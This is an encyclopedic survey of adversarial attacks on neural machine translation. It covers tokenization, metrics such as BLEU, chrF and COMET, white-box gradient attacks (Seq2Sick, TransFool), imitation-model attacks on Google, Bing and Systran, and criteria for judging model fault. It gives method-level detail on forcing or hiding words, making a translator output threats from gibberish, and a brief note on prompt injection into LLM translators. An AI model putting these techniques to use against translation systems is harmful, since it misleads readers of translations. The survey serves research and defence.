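# Adversarial robustness of neural machine translation and the tasks used to measure it

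## What counts as an adversarial input to a translation model?

Neural machine translation has been the dominant approach to translating text by computer since about 2016. A neural network assigns probabilities to possible translations of a source text, and a search procedure looks for a probable one. These systems translate ordinary prose well, but a change to the source text that a human reader would barely notice, such as two transposed letters, can make the translation wrong. Some of these changes are accidental. When someone deliberately searches for such a change, the altered input is called an adversarial example. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers described it in 2013. It has to be adapted for translation because a sentence has no single correct translation, whereas a picture of a dog has one correct label.

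### How a translation model works

A translation model usually operates on subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most common way to produce them is byte-pair encoding. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of the technique, recounts that it began as a compression algorithm in 1994 and that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch applied it to translation in 2016. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words therefore tend to become one token and rare words several. To split a new text, the tokenizer replays the same merges in the same order. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that this procedure is deterministic, so a given word between two spaces always yields the same tokens.

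Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In the classic design an encoder transforms the vectors of the source text so that each one reflects its context, and a decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At every step the decoder computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the source text x and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these steps:

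p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The system picks a likely token, or keeps several of the best partial translations (beam search), and continues until the decoder produces an end marker. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step, and one misread word can cause errors elsewhere in the translation.

Most large language models have no separate encoder, so the source text is part of the context that the decoder continues. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 with a one-line instruction naming the two languages, then the source text, then "Target:", after which the model wrote the translation. The instruction and source text reach the model as one sequence of tokens with no firm boundary between them. This makes prompt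 injection possible, where the model follows instructions in the source text instead of translating them.

Translation models are now usually language models. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly shared tasks compare systems on fresh texts, most entrants built on language models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In a comparison in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), three models that reason before they answer (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GPT-6.1-Sol) averaged between 92 and 94 points out of 100, while the commercial service Microsoft Translator averaged 71. The order at the very top is somewhat doubtful because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two models used for scoring. A second scoring method, with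 a different judge, put Claude Opus 5.5 first.

Some current systems use more than one model. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, use a language model to write a series of candidate translations and language models to compare them in pairs and vote. An attacker would presumably have to spoil most of the candidates or sway the vote.

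### What one wrong letter does

Because the merges come from correctly spelt text for the most part, a misspelt word can fall apart. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how language models reassemble words from pieces, gives the example of "development", a single token for the models it examines:

| Change | Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | development | development |
| One letter deleted | develoment | de / vel / oment |
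| Two letters swapped | develpoment | de / vel / p / oment |
| One letter inserted | develfopment | dev / elf / op / ment |

A human reader sees almost the same word four times, but the model receives one familiar token in the first row and three or four unrelated tokens in each of the others. BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers are built on, splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into nat / ue / e. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) argues that no combination of the vectors for those three pieces approximates the vector for "nature".

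A misspelling changes both a word's letters and how the word is split into tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates the two effects by pairing each misspelling with a correctly spelt word that has the same number of tokens, so "youneg" (you / neg) is compared with "young" (y / oung). The unusual split seems to cause less trouble than the changed letters. *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models cope well with unusual splits of correct text. In *From Tokens to Words*, the intended word could be recovered from the internal states of Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, for 93.2% of correctly spelt words that the experimenters had split by hand, but for only 66% of words split by a typing error. Llama2-7B therefore often recovered the intended word despite the error, and newer models in the same study did so more often.

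Replacing letters in English text with their neighbours on the keyboard splits words into more tokens. Peters and Martins found that the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for an older English–French OPUS-MT model, and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. These counts don't measure the loss in translation quality, which can differ greatly between two models even when their input is equally fragmented.

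### From a wrong label to a wrong translation

The formal definition of an adversarial example was developed for classifiers. A text classifier also turns tokens into vectors, but it outputs one number, called a logit, for each possible label. Suppose a classifier of film reviews returns a logit of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, converts these into probabilities of about 82% and 18%, and the classifier returns the label with the highest logit. An attacker has to close the gap of 1.5 between the logits to change the label. Anyone who can see the logits can tell whether each attempt narrows the gap, well before the label changes.

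In a survey of the field, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, write the definition as

x′ = x + η,  f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y

where f is the classifier, x the original input, y its correct label and η the perturbation. A condition goes with it: η must not change the true label. For images, researchers enforce this by limiting how far any pixel may move, on the reasoning that a picture whose every pixel has shifted imperceptibly still shows the same thing. Text offers nothing of the kind. Nobody can change a letter by one per cent, readers notice most edits, and a single word can reverse a sentence.

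Meaning therefore has to do the work that distance does for images. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, require that the perturbation preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. Put in symbols, let M(x) be the translation that the model returns for x, and T(x) the set of all translations of x that a competent reader would accept. If M(x) belongs to T(x), then x′ is an adversarial example when

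x′ means the same as x, so that T(x′) = T(x), but M(x′) is not in T(x′).

This definition simplifies what happens in practice. Two sentences can be more or less close in meaning, a translation can be more or less wrong, and no one can list all of T(x) for any but the shortest sentences. But the definition does make clear that there are two conditions, one on the attacker's edit and one on the model's output, so an experiment that checks only the output leaves the condition on the edit untested.

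### Kinds of attack and access

Noise and attacks can be spelled identically; they differ in how the input was chosen. "Puorquoi" for the French "pourquoi" (why) may be a typo or the result of a search for a misspelling that makes the model fail. *Adv-BERT* (2020) put typing errors into English sentences for BERT to classify by sentiment. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text. One error in a random word lowered it to 86.1%, and one error in the word to which the model's output was most sensitive lowered it to 69.0%, while an error in the least sensitive word lowered it by barely a point. The advantage of targeting sensitive words disappeared with more errors. At seven per sentence, accuracy was 51.6% with random placement and 53.0% with targeted placement. Random noise thus measures how well a model performs on average, while an attack measures how badly it can perform when only a few changes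 are allowed.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, and a targeted attack seeks a particular one. Zhang and colleagues note that the two are the same for a classifier with two labels, because there is only one wrong answer. In translation, an untargeted attack succeeds if the translation gets bad enough in any way, whereas a targeted attack has to insert or remove something specific. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) chose a keyword in advance and perturbed source texts to make it appear in the translation, succeeding on more than 75% of sentences against the models of that time. Other attacks try to remove a chosen word from the translation.

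Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each token's vector would affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and compare the outputs, as is normally the case for users of a commercial translation service.

### Scoring a translation

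Since researchers cannot obtain all of T(x), they compare the model's output with one or a few of its members, the reference translations. BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, counts how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference translation, giving credit only for exact matches, and penalizes output that is too short.

A simplified version of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs can score a dangerous mistranslation slightly higher than a correct translation. If the reference translation is "the patient must not drive", the dangerous output "the patient must drive" matches it on all four of its words and two of its three word pairs. The geometric mean of 4/4 and 2/3 is 0.82. Because the output is one word short, this is multiplied by a penalty of e^(1 − 5/4), or 0.78, which gives 0.64. The correct output "the patient may not drive" matches on four of five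 words and two of four pairs, has no penalty, and scores 0.63. Standard BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words, and pools the counts over a whole test set.

chrF applies the same idea to sequences of characters, usually up to six. It combines precision P, the share of the output's sequences found in the reference translation, with recall R, the share of the reference translation's sequences found in the output, as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall the greater weight. A translation with "drives" where the reference translation has "drive" earns most of the credit under chrF and none for that word under BLEU. A missing "not" still costs only a few characters.

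COMET is a neural network that turns the source text, the translation and the reference translation into vectors and predicts the score a human judge would give. The widely used 2022 version learned from human ratings of earlier WMT translations. Because COMET does not count overlap with the reference, it can recognise a paraphrase. When the source text contains errors, the experimenter must choose whether to give COMET the clean or the noisy version. Peters and Martins use the clean one, so that typing errors affect the translation model but not the metric.

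The reliability of these scores is less settled than their wide use suggests. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that language models acting as judges were best at ranking whole systems, but that chrF and two other reference-based scores agreed better with people on individual passages. In the 2026 figures, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, the language models did better on both. Averaged over the system and passage levels, the best official entry scored 0.830 for agreement with human ratings, compared with 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET and 0.725 for a subword version of BLEU. The organisers measured agreement on passages differently in the two years and covered different languages, so better judges may not explain all of the change. Much of the literature on attacks predates language-model judges and relies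 on the older scores.

### Many right translations, and sources that deserve new ones

An input x′ is adversarial to a classifier if f(x′) ≠ y, provided the true label has not changed. For a translator, a changed output, M(x′) ≠ M(x), is far from enough to show that x′ is adversarial, because the new output may be another valid translation in T(x). For example, "must not drive" may become "may not drive", and an overlap score will fall even though a reader would find no loss in quality. A translation can even improve as it moves away from the reference, since the reference is not always the best translation. When Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators rate human translations alongside machine output, the human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs.

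The edit may also change what the source text means, in which case a faithful translation should change too. Michel and colleagues give an example in which an unconstrained search replaces the first word of the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?) with "construisant" (building). A model that then writes something about building has made no mistake. Targeted attacks can have the same problem. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes an attack meant to force the Chinese word for "sleep" into a translation. The attack succeeded, but the perturbed English source now contained the word "sleeping", so the model had translated it correctly.

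Attacks usually keep their edits small to preserve the meaning of the source sentence. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) argues that this restricts the space an attack can search without guaranteeing that the meaning is preserved, since a swap or a deletion can reverse the sense of a sentence. For example, changing one letter turns "you may now drive" into "you may not drive". A model that translates the second sentence as a prohibition is correct, however much its output differs from the reference translation of the first.

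## How are inputs that break a translation found?

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token in a 20-token sentence and about 195 billion ways to change two. An attacker cannot have a model translate all the resulting sentences, and most are nonsense. The attacker is looking for sentences that read like the original but make the model fail, and most methods for finding them start from the model's gradient.

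The gradient attack used on images doesn't work on text, because tokens are discrete. For an image, the gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The attacker moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, and the result is still an image. But if the attacker moves the vector for "child" slightly, the new vector doesn't match any token. Letting the vectors move freely and rounding each one to the nearest real word at the end can also fail, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions even the nearest word can be far from the point the optimisation reached. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) tried this rounding method on 100 inputs to a text summarisation model, to force chosen keywords into the summaries, and it failed on all 100.

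### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The gradient can still rank possible replacements. Let L be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the reference translation a low probability. Let e be the vector of the present token, e′ the vector of a candidate replacement, and g the gradient of L at e. If the loss changed at a constant slope around e, then

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

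This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The last term, the estimated change in the loss, multiplies the change in each coordinate by the gradient for that coordinate and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose e = (0.2, 0.5) and g = (2.0, −1.0), and the attacker is considering two candidates:

| Candidate | e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss |
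|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.4 × 2.0 + (−0.1) × (−1.0) = 0.9 |
| B | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.4 × (−1.0) = −0.2 |

The attacker would try A, since B should make the translation slightly better. Because e · g is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank candidates by e′ · g alone (0.8 for A, −0.3 for B). One gradient computation therefore scores every token in the vocabulary at every position in the sentence. If the attacker wants a particular output, they use a loss L that falls as that output becomes more likely, and pick the candidate with the lowest estimate.

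The estimate is rough because replacing a token is a large change, and the slope of the loss changes over that distance. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) compared estimated and true increases in loss for edited German sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.61, which is high enough for shortlisting replacements but not for making the final choice. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) therefore takes the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position, runs the model on them, and keeps the replacement with the best actual loss. It reports that checking at least 10 tokens is critical to strong results.

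The formula doesn't account for meaning, so the highest-scoring replacement may be unrelated to the word it replaces. An attack therefore needs a separate constraint to preserve meaning. Michel and colleagues, for instance, allow only the original word's nearest neighbours in the model's vector space.

### Editing letters

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the estimate to single letters. They had white-box access to a model that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. The model builds each word's vector from its characters and passes it to a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. The attack can replace, insert or delete a letter, or swap two adjacent letters. The model receives each letter as a list of 0s with a single 1, so the estimate for a replacement is the gradient for the new letter minus the gradient for the old one.

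There are several ways to combine edits. The fastest computes the gradient once, chooses the best edit for each word, and makes all the edits together. A greedy search makes the single best edit, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Beam search keeps the five most promising edited sentences at each step, which takes more computation but is less likely to miss a better combination of edits. The greedy and beam searches could change up to 20% of the characters.

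Replacing one letter in every word, with the replacements chosen by gradient, lowered BLEU from clean scores of 26 to 38 to between 4.3 and 4.5 in the three languages. Replacing letters at random lowered it to between 6.1 and 7.0, and random swaps in German did slightly more damage than swaps chosen by gradient. Models this fragile fail whenever every word contains an error, however the attacker chooses the errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that untargeted damage is a poor basis for comparing attacks on translation.

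The gradient gave a clearer advantage when they wanted to remove one chosen word from the translation, such as a "not" or a "joked" that determines how a reader takes the sentence. For this they increased the loss on that word alone and ignored the rest of the output. In German, successful removals took 1.9 changed letters on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits, and the search needed about 1,900 queries per sentence instead of 7,800. These averages include removals that wrecked the rest of the sentence. To identify the clean ones, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed

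BLEU(T, T′) / BLEU(T, T*)

where T is the original translation, T′ the new one, and T* the original with only the chosen word blanked out. A ratio near 1 means that the attack removed the word and left almost everything else alone.

Changing the word into a specific other word is harder. The search now lowers the loss on the new word, and the success rate depends heavily on the probability the model already assigned to that word. Attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often with the model's hundredth choice as with its second. In one published example, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the translation. The model was not a strong translator even without the attack, since it had translated "Geigenbauer" (violin maker) as "wizard maker" in the clean sentence.

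The only constraint on meaning was that an edited word must not be another word in the vocabulary. This rules out changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), which a model should translate differently, but still allows replacing "Wettbewerb" (competition) with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", as another of the published attacks did. No German reader could recover the original word from that string, so the example is weak evidence of whether the model is worse than a person at reading misspelt text.

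### Avoiding or forcing words in the output

Seq2Sick, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, replaces whole words and also needs white-box access. For translation, they tested it on a word-level recurrent model that translated 500 English image captions, averaging 11.5 words, into German. The search moves the vectors of all the source words together, but it projects them back onto real words after every step instead of once at the end, so each new gradient is computed on a sentence made of real words.

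One version of the attack tries to change the translation at every position. Let zₜ(y) be the logit of word y at output position t, and sₜ the word that originally stood there. The search minimises

Σₜ max(−ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max over y ≠ sₜ of zₜ(y))

If the original word has a logit of 5.0 and the highest-scoring alternative has 3.5, the position adds 1.5 to the loss. Once the alternative leads by the margin ε, the position adds −ε, and increasing the lead further does not lower the loss.

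The other version forces a keyword k into the translation at any position. Its loss is

min over t of max(−ε, max over y ≠ k of zₜ(y) − zₜ(k))

To make a chosen keyword appear in the translation, the search reduces the smallest gap between the keyword's score and the top-scoring word's score at any position. If the gaps at three positions are 4.0, 0.7 and 3.0, the loss is 0.7 and the search works on the second position. With several keywords, the losses are added together. Once one keyword has the highest score at a position, the others can't use that position, because otherwise two keywords could compete for the same place.

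A penalty keeps the number of edits low. The usual penalty, the sum of squared changes, is 4 when one word's vector moves by 2 but only 2 when two vectors move by 1 each, so minimizing it tends to change every word a little. Seq2Sick instead uses the sum of the unsquared lengths (the group lasso), which is 2 in both cases and tends to push small changes to exactly zero. Another penalty keeps the vectors close to those of real words.

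| Goal | Success rate | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|
| A different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These rates are less impressive once the altered sentences are examined. Changing 3.5 words in an 11.5-word caption rewrites almost a third of it. One attack turned "A child is splashing in the water" into "A children is unionists in the water". The German output still contained "Wasser" (water), but one place further to the right, so the attack succeeded under a criterion that compares the translations position by position. To force "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into another translation, the search replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes", for which a competent human translator would also have written "Hund".

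Cheng and colleagues tested whether their attack preserves meaning, though they used summarisation inputs and measured only sentiment. An online classifier gave a different sentiment label to only 2.2% of 500 perturbed texts, which they took as evidence that the attack preserves meaning. This evidence is weak because a neutral sentence can lose its subject and verb and still be neutral.

They also attacked a Transformer that reads subword tokens, the design behind nearly all later translation models, and the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower. They concluded that text-generating models are harder to attack than image classifiers, because the attacker cannot make imperceptibly small changes and the range of possible outputs is enormous.

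### Finding substitutes that read naturally

Later attacks put the constraint on meaning into the search itself, with the help of a language model. The objective that Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, minimise is

L_adv + 20 × L_sim + 1.8 × L_LM

L_adv is the average log-probability of the reference translation's tokens, so lowering it makes the correct translation less likely. L_sim measures how far the new tokens are from the old ones in a language model's vector space, and L_LM measures how improbable the new sentence is under that language model. The loss weights were chosen by trial and error.

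In each round, TransFool moves all the token vectors a small step along the gradient and then projects each onto the nearest token. Most return to the original token and a few move to a neighbour. If the resulting sentence has not been tried before, the translation model translates it. The search stops when BLEU falls to 40% of its original value or after 500 rounds. TransFool measures distance in the language model's space because neighbours in a translation model's space are often not similar in meaning. Using the translation model's vectors instead left the success rate about the same but lowered an automatic similarity score between the original and altered source texts from 0.85 to 0.78.

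TransFool commits to a particular token at every projection. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, postpone that decision. They give each position in the sentence a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, with the original token favoured at the start, and optimise the probabilities:

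1. The search draws a soft sample at each position, for example 90% "group", 8% "team" and 2% everything else. The method for doing this, Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise to the tokens' scores and then applies a softmax.
2. It blends the token vectors in the same proportions and feeds the blend to the model. A small change in the scores now causes a small change in the input, so the gradient can pass all the way back to the scores.
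3. It adjusts the scores to make the reference translation less likely while keeping the sentence similar to the original, as judged by a language model that reads each token in context.
4. After 100 rounds it draws 100 real sentences from the distributions and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU.

The relaxed optimisation takes roughly 8 seconds per sentence on a data-centre GPU, compared with 26 for TransFool. Both attacks count as successful when BLEU drops by more than half. The table gives their white-box success rates against Marian, a family of compact translation models, and mBART50, a multilingual model from Facebook. It also includes the nearest-neighbour attack of Michel and colleagues and Sadrizadeh and colleagues' untargeted version of Seq2Sick. The figures for the relaxed optimisation come from a different set of news sentences, so small differences from TransFool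 mean little.

| Attack | Marian, English–French | Marian, English–German | mBART50, English–French | mBART50, English–German | Tokens changed (Marian, English–French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 36.5% | 39.2% | 30.8% | 36.0% | 19.2% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 27.0% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 14.0% |
| TransFool | 69.4% | 69.5% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 13.9% |
| Relaxed optimisation | 71.8% | 72.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 12.2% |

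TransFool had similar success from English into Chinese, with 73.8% against Marian and 57.5% against mBART50.

BLEU falls when a model mistranslates a sentence, but also when it correctly translates an edit that changed the meaning, so these figures are not the share of sentences that the models mistranslated. In one TransFool example, the attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence that called Oregon the most eager participant in an experiment. The French output correctly named Quebec but wrongly left out that it was the most eager, and BLEU penalises both differences. In another example, the attack changed "devices" to "vehicles", "controversial" to "unjustified", "state" to "city" and "outdated" to "clearer", and the German translation reflected all four changes.

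Sadrizadeh and colleagues looked for damage that such edits could not explain. They translated English sentences into French and back, and the similarity between each sentence and its round-trip translation fell from 0.81 for the originals to 0.73 for the perturbed versions. This suggests that the model did worse, but the drop is modest for an attack that usually halves BLEU. They also asked people to rate French translations of the perturbed English. The raters preferred the human reference translation of the original sentence to the model's translation of the perturbed one. This is evidence that the model did worse, although people might have preferred the human translation without any attack. Raters scored the similarity of the perturbed sentences to the originals at 67.8 out of 100, which the rating guidelines describe as roughly equivalent with some details different, and in a medical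 or legal text those details might matter most.

### Choosing where to edit

Attention weights determine how much each source token contributes when the model computes an output token. Zeng and Xiong (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, used the weights for the first output token to decide which source words to replace, since an early mistake affects the rest of the translation. They had white-box access to the model they attacked, a standard Transformer that translated United Nations documents from English into Chinese. They chose the replacements with an adversarial training method that Yong Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, which uses language models to generate words that fit the sentence and the gradient to select among them. The language models' candidate lists were the only constraint on meaning.

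Because the replacement procedure stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of position. BLEU was 17.4 when the attack chose positions using attention, 19.2 when it chose them at random, and 22.2 when it favoured words with large gradients. Oddly, favouring large gradients made the attack weaker than choosing at random. This may be because the size of a gradient shows how steep the loss is at a word, but not whether an acceptable substitute lies in the direction that increases the loss. The first-order estimate takes that direction into account.

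Edits near the start of a sentence damaged the translation more than edits near the end, in both Chinese and Japanese output. Zeng and Xiong attribute this to word order, saying that in these language pairs the first output words depend mostly on the first source words. They don't expect the method to work on models that produce a translation in some other order.

### Attacking without access to the gradient

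An attacker with black-box access can repeatedly replace a word, submit the sentence, and keep the change if the translation gets worse. This takes many queries. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran WSLS, a word-replacement attack from 2021, against mBART50, it needed between 1,262 and 1,782 queries per sentence. It succeeded on 56% of sentences into French, 44% into German and 40% into Chinese.

An attack needs far fewer queries if it takes its gradients from another model. The black-box version of TransFool computes gradients on Marian and uses mBART50 only to test the resulting sentences. It needed 23 to 36 queries and succeeded on 70%, 67% and 63% of sentences in the same three languages. The relaxed optimisation reached 66% into French and 62% into German with 100 queries. TransFool also succeeded on 68% of sentences against Google Translate's English–French service in early 2023. Gradients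 from an English–French model also worked against Google's English–German service, with a success rate of 67%.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues infer that different translation models share the same failure modes. That may be true, but the success criterion offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. Any competent translator given "Quebec" will write "Quebec", and its BLEU score will fall. Consistent with this, TransFool succeeded more often against mBART50 when it used Marian's gradients (70% into French) than when it used mBART50's own (61%), and it also changed more of the source text (17% of tokens instead of 11%).

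Wallace and colleagues instead trained copies of the systems they wanted to attack. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations, and trained a model on each service's output. The copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text. They estimated that the data for one copy cost as little as $10. They then attacked the copies using the first-order estimate and submitted the resulting inputs to the real services in April 2020.

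One attack searched for changes to the source text that would turn a word of the translation into its opposite. The search could not insert the intended mistranslation or its synonyms into the source, which ruled out the method Seq2Sick used to obtain "Hund". It changed 10% to 13% of the tokens, with no further check on meaning.

| Service | Success against the copy | Share of those that also worked on the service |
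|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% |

Multiplying the two columns gives success rates on the real services of about 19%, 10% and 18% of the sentences tried. These are far below the white-box rates, but the attackers had access only to the translations they paid for. Attacks made with an ordinary model trained on public data did worse, and only 8.8% of them also worked on Google. The clearest example is a cry for help in which the attack changed "100°F" to "102°F". Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22 °C, when 102°F is about 39 °C. The edit changed the temperature by only two degrees Fahrenheit, but the translation turned dangerous heat into mild weather, so the model is plainly at fault.

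Wallace and colleagues also searched for gibberish that models translate into offensive or threatening text. They started with a source text that had such a translation and replaced as many tokens as they could without changing the output. Google translated one of the resulting strings as a German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country". Between 11% and 17.5% of the inputs found using the copies also worked on the services. The model's error is to produce a fluent sentence from meaningless text, so these inputs differ from the usual adversarial examples, in which the source text still has a meaning to preserve.

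The last group of attacks works on almost any source text. The search appends seven random tokens to each sentence in a batch, averages the gradient over the batch, and replaces the tokens one at a time until they have the desired effect on most of the sentences. For Systran, the search produced the German word "Siehe" (see) repeated seven times. With these tokens appended, Systran's translations scored 5.5 BLEU against its own translations of the same sentences without them. With either of two random seven-token strings, the score was around 60. In 76 of 100 tests, another phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and everything after it. The output is still fluent, so a reader who sees only the translation can't tell that anything is missing.

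The phrase that worked on Bing was a conspicuous jumble of German and English. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar effect by inserting a single word between two sentences. They chose the word so that the whole text still reads naturally. The attacked models left the second sentence untranslated in more than half of cases. The researchers point out that someone could use this to hide information from readers of the translation.

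### Old results and newer models

Most of these figures come from older systems. Ebrahimi and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues mainly attacked recurrent networks, which Transformers have since replaced, and the results on Google, Bing and Systran describe those services as they were in 2020 or early 2023. None of the experiments attacked a translator that was known to be a large language model. The first-order estimate should still apply to language models with public weights, because they also turn each source token into a vector, but we can't infer from success rates on Marian how often the attacks would succeed on these models.

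Black-box attacks on language models have improved, but mostly on tasks other than translation. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, using the attacked model's responses to learn which edits work. On natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker cut accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. The experiments also covered question answering but not translation. The inference result does not imply a similar result on translation, because an inference model chooses among only a few labels and the attacker needs to change just that one choice.

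Recent searches aimed at translation are instead mostly designed to produce fluent source texts that are hard to translate, as in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) and *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026). Human raters confirmed that the second paper's rewritten texts led to substantially worse translations. But the rewriting preserves the original meaning only approximately, and a harder text would also give a human translator more trouble.

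## When a translation changes, how can one tell that the model is at fault?

A fall in BLEU alone cannot establish that the model made a mistake, as TransFool's change of "Oregon" to "Quebec" showed. A new human translation of each altered sentence would show whether it did, but an attack may try hundreds of alterations per sentence, so researchers have looked for evidence that is easier to obtain. Some estimate how much meaning the edit destroyed and compare that with the damage to the translation. Others compare the new translation with the altered source text, or make only edits whose correct effect on the translation they know in advance.

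### Weighing the loss in the source text against the loss in the translation

Michel and colleagues measure the loss on both sides. They compare the perturbed source text x′ with the original x, which gives a similarity s_src between 0 and 1. They then compare the model's translations of both, M(x) and M(x′), with the reference translation y, and compute the share of the original score that the attack removed:

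d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, M(x)) − s_tgt(y, M(x′))) / s_tgt(y, M(x))

If M(x′) scores at least as well as M(x), d_tgt is 0. The attack succeeds when

s_src(x, x′) + d_tgt > 1

which is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src. The translation must lose a larger share of its similarity than the source text does. Suppose an edit leaves the source text 0.80 similar to the original, and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Then d_tgt is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, the sum is 1.05, and the attack narrowly succeeds. Dividing by the clean score stops an attack from looking stronger merely because the language pair is easy and the model has more points to lose.

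The criterion works with any measure of similarity. With chrF on both sides, it gives these results for two attacks that swap or repeat letters, against a recurrent French–English model:

| | Successful attack | Failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès. | C'était en Juillet 1969. |
| Perturbed | Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès. | C'étiat en Jiullet 1969. |
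| Reference translation | They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits. | This is from July, 1969. |
| Translation of original | They direct it directly by engaging more cases. | This was in July 1969. |
| Translation of perturbed | .. de plus. | This is. in 1969. |
| s_src | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| d_tgt | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The successful attack is convincing, since a French reader can still make out the sentence and the model returns almost nothing. The criterion works less well for the failed attack. The translation loses the month, which a reader would surely call an error. But two readable typos greatly lower the chrF score of such a short sentence, and the damaged output happens to begin with "This is", as the reference does, so its score did not fall. The sum is probably more reliable as an average over many sentences than as a judgment of one.

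Michel and colleagues checked the automatic scores against human ratings. Raters compared 900 pairs of original and perturbed French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English reference translations and model outputs, on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning, or nonsense) to 5 (same meaning and well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided where they disagreed. chrF had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings in French and 0.50 in English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU, so it is the better choice, though still a loose guide to meaning. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A pair can still score above 78 after its meaning changes, because replacing "now" with "not" alters only one character.

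They then compared three versions of a gradient attack that replaces three words per sentence. One version allows any replacement, another only the word's ten nearest neighbours, and the last only swaps letters inside a word, or repeats the final letter when no swap will do. These are the averages for a German–English Transformer that reads subword tokens:

| Allowed replacements | s_src | d_tgt | Sum |
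|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.715 | 0.251 | 0.966 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.759 | 0.186 | 0.945 |
| Letter swaps | 0.871 | 0.184 | 1.055 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translations most, but only the letter swaps consistently averaged above 1 across the models and languages in the study, meaning that the translation lost more than the source text did. Part of their lead comes from chrF, because a few swaps leave most of a sentence's character sequences intact. With METEOR, which also recognises word stems and synonyms, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved the source text better in Czech and German.

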